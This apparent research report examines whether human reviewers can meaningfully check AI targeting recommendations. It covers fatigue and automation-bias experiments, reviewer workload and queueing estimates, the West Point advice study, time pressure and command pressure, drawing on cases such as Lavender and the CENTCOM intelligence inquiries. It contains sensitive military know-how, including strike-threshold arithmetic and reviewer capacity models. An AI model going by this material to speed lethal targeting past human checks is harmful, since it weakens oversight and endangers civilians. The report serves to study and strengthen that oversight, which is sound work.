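Psychologists in Berlin tested these ideas in an experiment published in 2011. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening the relevant readings. For half of them, the aid also carried out the response once they agreed. Everyone completed one session during the day and another between 04:00 and 08:00, after more than 20 hours awake. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect. It made only one mistake per student, late in the second session.

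Seven of the 16 students who encountered this mistake during the day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night. Tired students also checked more, opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% during the day, and taking about 23 seconds instead of 20. This contradicts the prediction that tired people check less.

With the aid, the students correctly identified more than 98% of faults, and those with the more automated version found faults as quickly at night as during the day. But at night they reported more effort and responded more slowly in a side task. When the researchers took the aid away for the last 40 minutes, students who had used the more automated version struggled considerably more at night than during the day.

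The difference between seven errors and one is large but fragile. If sleep had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Two more errors at night would raise that figure to about 25%. The students had also lost only one night's sleep, and each could fully check a diagnosis in under half a minute. The researchers thought the extra care might depend on a fairly light workload.

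A more recent paper, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), analysed results from 36 active-duty American personnel trained to find threatening objects in sonar images of the seabed. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched four sets of images. In three of the sets, software circled possible targets, with some false alarms and misses. The table shows the participants' average results with the software's help.

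| | Rested | Just after midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Confidence in their own false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Minutes to finish | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Fatigue coincided with these operators being more confident in their false alarms and trusting the aid less, although the aid behaved exactly as before. It did not make them accept more wrong cues or reject more correct ones. In real operations, the Navy uses these confidence ratings to help decide which assets to send to confirm or neutralise a threat. A tired operator can therefore cause worse decisions later, even while finding as many targets as before.

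The experiment does not show that the aid protected operators from the effects of fatigue. Nobody searched without it while tired, and in an earlier study by the same group, performance held up without an aid. Rested operators found about the same share of targets with the aid (79.4%) as without it (78.7%). Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice explain the steady results. Practice may also explain the shorter search times, and longer experience of the aid's mistakes may have reduced trust in it.

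Together, the two experiments are good evidence against assuming that one sleepless night makes people accept whatever a machine recommends, but they are weak evidence about people who have slept four hours a night for three weeks. The effect of hours awake also can't be separated from the effect of time of day, because the tired sessions took place at night or in the early morning.

### A rested and a tired reviewer

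If prolonged fatigue weakens checking, more errors will reach the commander even though the software has not changed. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If a rested reviewer catches 70 of the errors and a tired reviewer catches only 40, the number that reach the commander doubles from 30 to 60.

To offset the reviewer's fatigue, the supplier would have to halve the software's errors. If there were 50 wrong recommendations and the tired reviewer still caught 40% of them, 30 would get through, as many as the rested reviewer missed with the original software. Halving the errors may not be enough, though, because people tend to stop searching too early when what they are looking for is rare. If the tired reviewer caught only 20% of the 50 errors, 40 would get through.

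A second tired reviewer would help, but the two together would still catch fewer errors than one rested reviewer. If they made their mistakes independently, they would catch 64 of the original 100 errors. Two people looking at the same screen at the end of the same shift will probably miss many of the same errors, so they would catch fewer than 64.

The tired staff in this example might still do better with the software than without it. To do better without it, they would have to make fewer than 60 errors in the same 1,000 cases, and tired people might make many more. The example leaves out how many of the 900 correct recommendations each reviewer rejects.

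### Tired people and language models

No public study appears to have tested how tired military staff or civilians use language models. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that the full extent of automation bias in Army units under combat stress is still unknown. He suggests that a sleep-deprived unit might make far more AI-related errors than a rested one, but this is a hypothesis for the Army to test.

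Tired people may find language models harder to check than the Berlin aid. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about, and a model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible. The model also writes in the same voice about every subject, so a user without specialist knowledge has little way to tell which answers are weak.

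Checking can also take much longer. A student in Berlin needed about 23 seconds to open a few readings, but an analyst verifying a summary of forty reports may have to read all forty. She also has to remember the early reports when she reaches the end, and sleep loss clearly impairs the ability to learn new material.

The usual remedies for overreliance may work less well on tired users. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes their drawbacks. Explanations can backfire, and statements of uncertainty help little if the model is badly calibrated. Some systems make users think through a problem before accepting an answer, but this takes mental effort and can lead them to reject good advice. A feature that improved checking in a daytime test might therefore become a nuisance at four in the morning, and only a test with tired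 users would show whether it does.

### Should a machine take over the dull watching?

The strongest argument for machine advice is that software does well at the tasks tired people do worst. Sonar operators can inspect a whole set of images without finding a threat, and sleep loss harms sustained attention most. Software examines the last image of the night as thoroughly as the first. It could also have kept the artillery teams' map up to date and warned them, even in the thirtieth hour, that the target was a hospital.

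Leaving routine watching to software could let an intelligence staff sleep longer and keep its judgement for decisions that need it. The extra sleep might help more than the software's output. In a computer model that Belenky and colleagues cite, an artillery unit sleeping four hours a night delivered more accurate fire for the first two or three days than one sleeping seven hours. After that it delivered less each day, despite having three more hours to work. The benefit of using software this way depends on the army giving the saved time to rest. If it cuts the staff instead, the people who remain may work longer shifts than before.

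The opposing argument is that people who hand over a task lose track of it and eventually forget how to do it. According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, people who rely too heavily on automation can be unprepared when control returns to them, and fatigue makes this worse. The difficulties in Berlin after the aid disappeared are direct evidence of this problem, but they arose after only two hours of help, so they probably reflect lost awareness or rhythm more than lost skill.

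There is much less evidence of lasting skill loss among military analysts. Hay cites preliminary studies in education and cognitive science in which people who relied heavily on AI put less effort into solving problems. He also describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often, and talked to one another less, than crews with paper ones. These findings make the concern plausible, but none of the studies measured whether an analyst who has used Maven for a year can still find a launcher without it.

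Whether AI helps a staff depends largely on how often the system will be unavailable. Suppose a staff practised in working without AI misses 20 important objects an hour. With AI it misses 10, but after months of relying on the system it misses 40 an hour whenever the system fails. On these hypothetical figures, the staff misses fewer objects overall with AI unless the system is down for more than a third of the time.

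That average weights every hour equally. An enemy who jams the links just before attacking can choose the hour when the staff is most tired and misses do the most harm. Regular practice without the aid should reduce the danger, but it takes time the staff could spend sleeping.

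## Time pressure: how many recommendations a staff can check

Even a rested staff will let errors through if recommendations arrive faster than people can read them. Verification time is how many minutes a person has to check one recommendation before deciding. It depends on the number of reviewers and how much the software sends them, so an evaluator can estimate it before a trial.

### Ten reviewers and a day's nominations

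Suppose ten reviewers are on duty at all times and do nothing but check target nominations. Together they have 600 minutes of review time an hour, or 14,400 a day. If the system produces 1,000 nominations a day, each nomination can get 14.4 minutes of review. At 5,000 a day, each can get 2.9 minutes.

The XVIII Airborne Corps cell that officials compare with the 2,000-strong cell of 2003 has 20 people, enough to keep ten on duty if everyone works twelve-hour shifts. They also have to plan, write orders and brief the commander, so 2.9 minutes per recommendation is an overestimate.

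A proper check might take ten minutes. The reviewer compares the image with an older one of the same place, finds out how old each source is, looks for civilians nearby and consults the list of sites that forces must not strike. Ten reviewers working around the clock can do 1,440 checks a day, which is enough for 1,000 nominations but covers only 29% of 5,000. If each check still takes ten minutes, 3,560 nominations are waiting at the end of the first day, and the last will wait another 59 hours. To avoid that backlog, reviewers have to shorten the checks or let some nominations through unchecked.

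The table compares these responses under hypothetical assumptions: 10% of nominations are wrong, a ten-minute check catches 70% of the wrong ones, a 2.9-minute check catches 40%, and reviewers never reject a correct nomination.

| Nominations a day and what reviewers do | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, full check of each | 900 | 30 | 0 |
| 5,000, full check of 1,440, the rest wait | 1,296 | 43 | 3,560 |
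| 5,000, short check of each | 4,500 | 300 | 0 |
| 5,000, full check of 1,440, the rest approved unchecked | 4,500 | 399 | 0 |

With short checks, a fivefold rise in volume produces a tenfold rise in wrong approvals, because there are more wrong nominations and reviewers miss a larger share of them. In this example, short checks still let fewer errors through than checking 1,440 nominations properly and approving the rest unseen. The reverse would be true if short checks caught less than about 20% of the errors. An evaluator therefore has to measure how many errors people catch at each length of check.

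The army could also add reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 nominations would take 35 people on duty at a time, or a team of about 70. That is still a small fraction of 2,000, so careful checking need not cancel the software's savings in staff. But the 35 reviewers on duty would have almost no time to spare.

### Why bursts cause delay

At 1,000 nominations a day, about 42 arrive in an average hour, and ten reviewers can check 60. If an enemy attack produces 300 in one hour, 240 are still waiting at the end of that hour, and the last of them will wait another four hours. Once arrivals return to normal, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 18 an hour, so clearing it takes about 13 hours.

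Smaller variations also cause delay when reviewers are busy nearly all the time. The next table uses a standard formula for queues, which Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that nominations arrive at random and that checks vary in length around an average of ten minutes.

| Nominations a day | Share of the ten reviewers' time in use | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
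| 1,000 | 69% | under 1 minute |
| 1,296 | 90% | 7 minutes |
| 1,368 | 95% | 17 minutes |
| 1,426 | 99% | 96 minutes |

Between the second row and the last, volume rises by 10% and the average wait becomes about 14 times as long. At 95%, a vehicle moving at 20 km/h can travel more than 5 km before anyone begins to check its nomination.

Waits in a war would probably be longer than these, because nominations do not arrive independently. One attack produces many sightings at once, an enemy can release decoys together, and a repaired link may deliver several hours of stored reports within minutes. Sorting the queue by urgency gets the top nominations checked sooner, but it makes the others wait longer and relies on the software to rank all of them correctly.

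If a manager cut the staff from ten reviewers to seven because the ten were idle for nearly a third of the day, the seven could just handle 1,000 nominations a day. But they would be busy 99% of the time, and any burst would leave them far behind.

### What a "target" means in the reported volumes

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Katrina Manson's account that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. These are capacity figures, not counts of the targets that staff reviewed or forces struck on a particular day. A "processed" target could be anything from a detection that the system stores to a nomination that a commander approves.

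The rise from 1,000 to 5,000 also may not be independent evidence of faster work. According to CSIS, the unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The higher figure is exactly five times the lower one, so it could be a projection from the official's claim.

Other sources use the number 1,000 for different things. CSIS uses it for targets struck on the first day of the Iran war, while Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* uses it for targets that Maven can nominate. According to Probasco, the Army's goal is 1,000 decisions in one hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, which would give ten reviewers dividing the work 36 seconds for each decision.

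Reported wartime output is much lower than 5,000 a day. Kraus writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps, while helping Ukraine in 2022, shared 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its record day. Ten reviewers could have spent 54 minutes on each of the 267, although nobody has published how many detections the staff examined and rejected to find them. In Iran, American forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first ten days, Manson said on Bateman and Manson's podcast. At that average of 600 a day, the same ten reviewers would have 24 minutes for each target.

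Even a count of strikes doesn't show how rushed the reviews were. Staffs choose some targets long before a war and can check them then. Others, which the military calls dynamic targets, are moving or weren't on the list before the war. A thousand strikes in a day could follow months of checking or only a few minutes of it. Manson also cautioned in her interview with Hendrix that AI may not be the reason for the high number of strikes.

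The largest published figure is for a list built up over time. Israel's Lavender system reportedly identified 37,000 potential human targets at one point, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. Ten reviewers working around the clock would need almost 26 days to spend ten minutes on each person.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how future officers use advice when they have only seconds to look at an aircraft. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

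After five practice rounds without time pressure, each cadet completed ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. The cadets gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

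| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, modelled share of wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ because they divide by different totals. Nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right, so including those rounds lowers the rate. The model used only rounds with wrong advice, 870 across both groups, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. An evaluator who wants to know how often people accept a wrong recommendation should use 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

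These rates still include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and matched the wrong advice, so they had no right answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If they did as well in the later rounds, cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and civilians about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

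The 45% figure for rejecting right advice is not a usable estimate of algorithm aversion, because the count seems to include people who kept a first answer that was already right. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice, the 229 recorded rejections would be 89% of them, which is implausible for people who could usually identify the aircraft themselves. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but they acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

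The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that adjustment cannot fully remove differences in effort or understanding. The cadets were also volunteers, about 45% of those invited, and received a little course credit.

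Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Civilians hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and responding that way would be sensible in a unit with reliable test reports. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers with the same habit could trust a model because of its test record after snow or new enemy equipment has made that record irrelevant.

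The experiment took about 12 minutes and nobody could die from a wrong answer, so it cannot show how fatigue, real danger or months of using the same system would affect a staff in war. It also did not test missed warnings, because participants always had an aircraft to judge.

The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas an army would normally use a system that is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Real staff might therefore accept a larger share of wrong recommendations than the cadets did. They might also be more careful, since they would know that people could die.

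### Does less time lead to more reliance?

The West Point results cannot show how time pressure affects the number of recommendations a staff can check, because every scored round had a time limit. The researchers also combined shorter limits with hidden features to make rounds harder, so their effects are difficult to separate.

The civilians came from an earlier experiment with the same design, *Bending the automation bias curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. As Kahn and colleagues summarise it, people were more likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested. Automation bias also followed a pattern similar to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding.

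The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, so they may have been past the stage at which a little knowledge is most misleading. The new analysis does not confirm this, because in its statistical model being a cadet predicted errors but knowledge of AI did not. The model might have missed a pattern in which errors rise and then fall as knowledge increases, but the cadets' advantage could also come from military training, selection or motivation.

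A direct experiment would give reviewers the same nominations, with a randomly assigned limit of three, ten or fifteen minutes for each. It would count the wrong nominations they accepted and the right ones they rejected. The nominations should require reviewers to compare several sources, because a result from looking at three features of an aircraft may not apply to a longer check.

Hurried people might accept the machine's answer because they have no time to form their own, or they might keep their first impression and ignore the machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. One incident can't show which error is more common, but it is enough reason to test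 for both.

The length of each check probably matters too. The sleepless students in Berlin checked carefully, but each check took them less than half a minute, and people might not stay as careful through a queue of 240 nominations.

### The case for speed

A rocket launcher can fire and drive away before a slow staff has finished discussing it, and if it escapes, it can fire again. A fair assessment of spending another ten minutes reviewing a target nomination has to count both the wrongful strike this may prevent and the people a real launcher may kill because of the delay.

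The older process was often too slow for such targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in one simulated fight, AI cut a decision that could take five hours to one hour and improved accuracy. If half of the remaining launchers leave every 20 minutes, about one in eight would still be there after one hour and almost none after five. Manson told Bateman that during the war in Ukraine, the time between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it sometimes fell to seconds.

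Speed can also improve a check. Defense One (2023) describes staff sharing data in real time so that a senior decision-maker could see whether civilians had approached a communications site since intelligence officers first spotted the site.

Software can save the most time before the check begins, while staff are gathering data. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that people once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, 3% is about 14 minutes. If software halved the time spent gathering data, an analyst could have more than four hours for analysis. Cukor's percentages are the impression of someone with a strong interest in the project, but they show how a faster process can leave more time for careful thought.

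In a March 2026 statement that CSET quotes, Admiral Cooper claimed more broadly that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. That would be welcome if he meant collecting images and matching records, but worrying if he meant checking whether a building is still a barracks.

Some officers think they have no choice but to automate. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's early support for Ukraine as commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, told Manson that America's adversaries would force it to. An army that takes an hour to approve each strike could well lose to one that takes five minutes. But the enemy's speed does not make a three-minute check more accurate, and an army wastes ammunition if its quick strikes hit decoys.

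### Approval without time to check

The opposing argument is that people provide little protection against errors they have no time to find. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the process has become so fast that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check. The officer who repeatedly clicked "accept" was sceptical at first but came to trust the system, although he could see little about why it had flagged each target.

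Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Lauren Kahn (2025) agrees that placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Unlike many critics, she argues that compulsory manual control can add to the workload of people already under stress and so cause accidents. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer performs the manoeuvre more safely. She wants armed forces to rely more on testing, training and rules for use.

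Her example shows that human control isn't always safer. But a catapult launch follows known physics and is much the same each time, so engineers can test the computer thoroughly. In target identification, the enemy deliberately changes the evidence and the landscape changes with the season, so past tests are a weaker substitute for checking each case.

More time would not fix every bad decision. Kahn and colleagues say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Citing a Washington Post article, they consider early reports that people had only seconds to decide on a strike likely to be wrong. If commanders accept weak evidence, a reviewer can spend an hour on a nomination and still approve it under the rules.

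Faster targeting may also increase the number of decisions. Kraus notes that it could lead commanders to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk. If a staff uses all the time it saves to process more nominations, it will have no more time to verify each one.

### Which decisions gain from speed

Whether a shorter check is worthwhile depends on how quickly the target will move. Suppose a staff receives 1,000 launcher nominations, 900 right and 100 wrong, and half of the remaining launchers leave every 20 minutes. A ten-minute check catches 70 of the wrong nominations, and a three-minute check catches 40.

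If the check is the only delay, about 636 of the 900 launchers are still there after a ten-minute check and 811 after a three-minute one. The shorter check gives the staff 175 more launchers to hit but leads to 30 more wrong approvals. A commander might accept that on an empty battlefield where the objects approved by mistake are sheds, but not beside a road full of refugees.

If the nominated targets are bridges, all 900 correct ones are still there after either check. The three-minute check doubles the wrong approvals from 30 to 60 and gains nothing unless a bridge is about to carry enemy troops. The same reasoning applies to the other decisions in the table.

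| Decision | Cost of delay | Cost of an error | Value of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning troops of incoming rockets | Deaths within seconds or minutes | Usually a false alarm, though too many may lead troops to ignore the next one | High |
| Striking a launcher before it moves | It escapes and may fire again | Possible deaths of civilians or friendly troops | High, if enough time remains for a check |
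| Sending ammunition to an artillery unit | The guns may run out | A wasted journey or a shortage elsewhere, which staff may be able to correct | High |
| Striking a fixed building | Often small for hours or days | Possible deaths that nobody can reverse | Usually low |
| Adding nominations that no weapon is free to strike | Usually none | Less time to check the others | Mostly apparent |

The third row resembles a case that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine, ammunition resupply for artillery units. They expect AI support to make resupply faster and more flexible with fewer people. A headquarters that wants speed could start with such decisions, where reviewers have a better chance of correcting a mistake before it harms anyone.

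The last row helps with the problem of 5,000 nominations. If the army has only enough weapons to strike 300 targets a day, raising nominations from 1,000 to 5,000 cannot increase the number of strikes. The extra nominations might help the staff choose better targets, but only if the software ranks nominations well. Reviewers could then fully check the nominations most likely to lead to a strike. Ten reviewers would have 48 minutes for each of 300 nominations, minus the time they spend on those they reject and on a sample of the lower-ranked ones.

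Staff can also check fixed targets before the fighting starts, which removes much of the time pressure. But a building's use can change between the check and the strike, so someone still has to confirm that the information is current. This should take less time than repeating the full check.

For moving targets, an evaluator should find out which step causes the delay. Suppose it takes 60 minutes to go from a first sighting to a decision, with 50 spent gathering data and ten on the check. Cutting the check to three minutes saves seven minutes, while halving the time spent gathering data saves 25 and still leaves ten minutes for the check.

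## Pressure from commanders: demands for targets, certainty and agreement

A staff with 48 minutes to check each nomination can still approve bad ones if its commander is eager for something to strike. Extra reviewers would solve a shortage of time, but they would answer to the same commander and feel the same pressure. Commanders may apply this pressure by demanding more targets, insisting on a firm answer, or issuing standing orders to trust the system. Staff may also feel pressure to follow machine advice because it protects them from blame if a strike goes wrong.

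### How pressure lowers the threshold for acting

Someone deciding on a strike can make two errors, hitting the wrong thing or sparing a real target. Call the costs of these errors C(wrong) and C(missed), and let p be the probability that the target is real. Striking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrong), and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C(missed). Striking costs less if p is higher than this threshold:

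C(wrong) ÷ (C(wrong) + C(missed))

If a commander considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as letting a real target escape, the threshold for striking is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90% confidence. If a superior then complains every morning about launchers that escaped, until each escape feels three times as bad as before, the threshold falls to 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 75%, although nobody has learned anything new about any target.

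Suppose the staff has 300 nominations. A hundred of them have a 95% probability of being right, another hundred 85%, and the rest 80%.

| Threshold | Strikes | Real targets hit | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 75% | 300 | 260 | 40 |

The lower threshold adds 165 hits and 35 wrong strikes. Under the original weighting, 35 wrong strikes are as bad as 315 missed targets, so the change does more harm than good. But if the enemy has started shelling a crowded town and each launcher really does three times as much harm as before, the extra hits are worth 495 of the original ones and the change is justified.

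A commander can lawfully lower the threshold for a reason like this. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law of war bans intentional attacks on civilians and civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but leaves commanders broad discretion within those limits. The limits still apply when a commander uses the formula, so a strike that would cause excessive civilian harm is unlawful even if the commander is completely certain about the target.

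The choice is hidden when the threshold falls without anyone in authority deciding to lower it. The written standard is still 90%, but the staff approve nominations at 75% because they know what the commander wants. Nobody records the change or the reason for it, so nobody can challenge it or reverse it when the shelling stops. Staff can also hide the choice by keeping the threshold at 90% but describing a 75% probability as "confirmed", so that the commander takes a risk without knowing it.

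The formula is reliable only if the probability put into it is accurate. In the earlier example, the screen showed 95% for flags that were right 28% of the time, and those flags would pass either threshold. The formula also omits the option of waiting for another look at the target, which an impatient commander may reject.

### More targets after the prepared list runs out

A former senior official who worked on AI in combat says in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces have worked through their prepared list of targets and commanders start asking how fast the staff can generate more.

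An Israeli source told the Israeli magazine +972 about the same demand during the war in Gaza. "We were constantly being pressured: bring us more targets," the source said in the interview, which The Conversation quotes. The staff had run through their existing targets very quickly.

Commanders can also meet such a demand by changing who counts as a target. Fortune (2024), summarising the +972 investigation, reports that Israel had previously allowed assassinations only of people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives, but became much less selective after the attack of 7 October 2023. Testing whether a system identifies people correctly would not detect this change, because the system can correctly identify a junior member whom the army would once have left alone. According to Common Dreams, the investigation drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers.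 These accounts are good evidence that some staff felt this pressure, but they can't show how widespread it was.

New targets also become harder to find as a campaign succeeds. Suppose an army has destroyed 150 of the 200 launchers in the earlier example, and the enemy has not replaced them. The same model now flags about 48 of the remaining 50 launchers and still raises 490 false alarms. Its precision falls from 28% to 9%. Staff who keep a record of the objects they have already rejected will do better, but they cannot find as many launchers as the commander expects from last week's count, because the enemy no longer has that many.

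Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, is concerned that AI could lead armies to cause more destruction even if every target it nominates is correct. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to attack every one, and armies have held back partly because they could not find more. In his illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. He describes this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether an army in a bitter war would cause less destruction without AI.

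The problem may be less severe in a war against a peer, because an enemy with several corps in the field offers far more real targets than Hamas did, and a commander might run out of ammunition first.

### Demands for a firm answer

A commander who asks "is it a launcher, yes or no?" has to make a decision, but the evidence may only support "probably". Senior officers may also make clear which answer they prefer. The best-documented American case occurred at U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, before staffs used AI to draft assessments.

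Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. Central Command was soon helping Iraqi forces fight back, while its intelligence staff reported on those forces' progress. In May 2015 an analyst complained that senior intelligence leaders were imposing a false story that the Iraqis were performing well and Islamic State was struggling.

The Pentagon's inspector general assigned more than 30 people to the case and interviewed 120 witnesses. Fine (2017) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* that the investigators did not find that anyone had falsified intelligence, or that leaders had systematically or intentionally distorted it. Their report did not conclude that anyone had committed misconduct (The Washington Times, 2017).

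However, almost half of the analysts who gave the investigators an opinion believed that leaders were skewing the intelligence in some way. They said leaders imposed a story, set a higher burden of proof for bad news and demanded extra sources. The investigators also examined the edits to a random sample of 140 reports. They found no statistically significant slant over the whole period, although between October 2014 and January 2015 a larger number of edits made Islamic State look weaker.

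An earlier inquiry by the House Joint Task Force (2016) was harsher. It found that the command's reports were consistently more optimistic than its own senior analysts' judgements, and typically more optimistic than events warranted. In a survey, 40% of analysts said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. Leaders repeatedly used unpublished reports from coalition forces to justify changes, apparently only in the optimistic direction. The task force studied four campaigns and had not received all the documents it requested.

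The two inquiries addressed partly different questions, since the inspector general concentrated on intent and the task force on how optimistic the reports were. Their findings about the resulting reports still conflict, because Fine also said that the leaders' edits had not produced a false narrative. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of 'Cooking the Books'* (2017) reports that the chairmen of the House committees emphasised his office's finding of an "understandable and widespread perception" of distortion.

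Requiring stronger evidence for bad news than for good could mislead a commander even if every sentence he reads is honest. Suppose a staff receives 100 reports of good news and 100 of bad news. In each group, half the reports are 70% likely to be true and half are 95% likely. If the staff include good news that is at least 60% likely to be true but require 90% for bad news, the commander reads all 100 reports of good news and only 50 of bad news, although the evidence was evenly balanced.

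If someone wrote this double standard into a language model's instructions, the model could apply it to every report. An investigator could at least read those instructions. At Central Command, analysts said that leaders had banned certain words, but the inspector general found no written list of them.

Fine attributed the analysts' distrust largely to an exhausting pace and to leaders who did not explain their changes. The staff also had the unusual task of assessing friendly forces, so a pessimistic report on the Iraqi army reflected badly on the American commanders training it. Staff who assess the damage from their own commander's strikes face a similar conflict of interest.

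### Orders to trust the system

A standing order can discourage checking even when staff have plenty of time for it. According to the +972 investigation quoted in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, the Israeli army gave officers "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen each person. Reports of how long each review took are disputed, but under such an order even an officer with time to check would have little reason to do so.

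The Israeli military says its tools only manage intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes automation bias, demands for large numbers of targets and fatigue as likely causes of hurried reviews. Nobody has published data that would separate the effect of demands for targets from the effects of automation bias and fatigue.

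An order to trust a system can be reasonable. If recent checks show that the system is right 99% of the time on one type of target, staff may do more good reviewing other nominations. The order should state the accuracy it relies on and who can suspend the order if conditions change.

The Pentagon's recent orders concern how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not how staff should treat a target nomination. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates the department's AI strategy memorandum to 9 January 2026. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" usually means how far an AI system does what people intend. Air University reports that Hegseth also said in a speech that the department now treats barriers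 in testing and evaluation as operational risks.

A critic writing for Inkstick objects that the memorandum measures success by speed of adoption, not reliability. It puts pressure on the people who decide whether a system is ready to avoid delay, though it does not require any reviewer to approve a strike. An officer whose superiors track adoption every month may hesitate to report that the software fails in snow. An official at Anthropic told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

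### What makes officers trust AI

Officers may not trust a system just because someone orders them to. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to the Modern War Institute. Each officer imagined a large war against a peer adversary and read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI. The descriptions randomly combined features such as the technology's purpose, precision and effect on civilians. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to values from 0 to 1.

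| Feature in the description | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Use for collecting intelligence | 0.68 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Going from the lowest number of deaths to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, while raising the system's contribution to the mission from medium to high increased trust by only 0.05. This suggests a commander could not easily win officers' trust by stressing how much a system helps the mission. But the comparison depends on the ranges Lushenko chose, and the range for civilian deaths was very wide.

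The descriptions stated how precise the technology was and how many people it would kill, which a real staff would have to estimate. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety or lack of sleep of a crisis, and no superior was demanding an answer. The officers were a convenience sample, so their views may not represent the wider military. The results are better evidence of what officers value in a system than of what they would do under orders.

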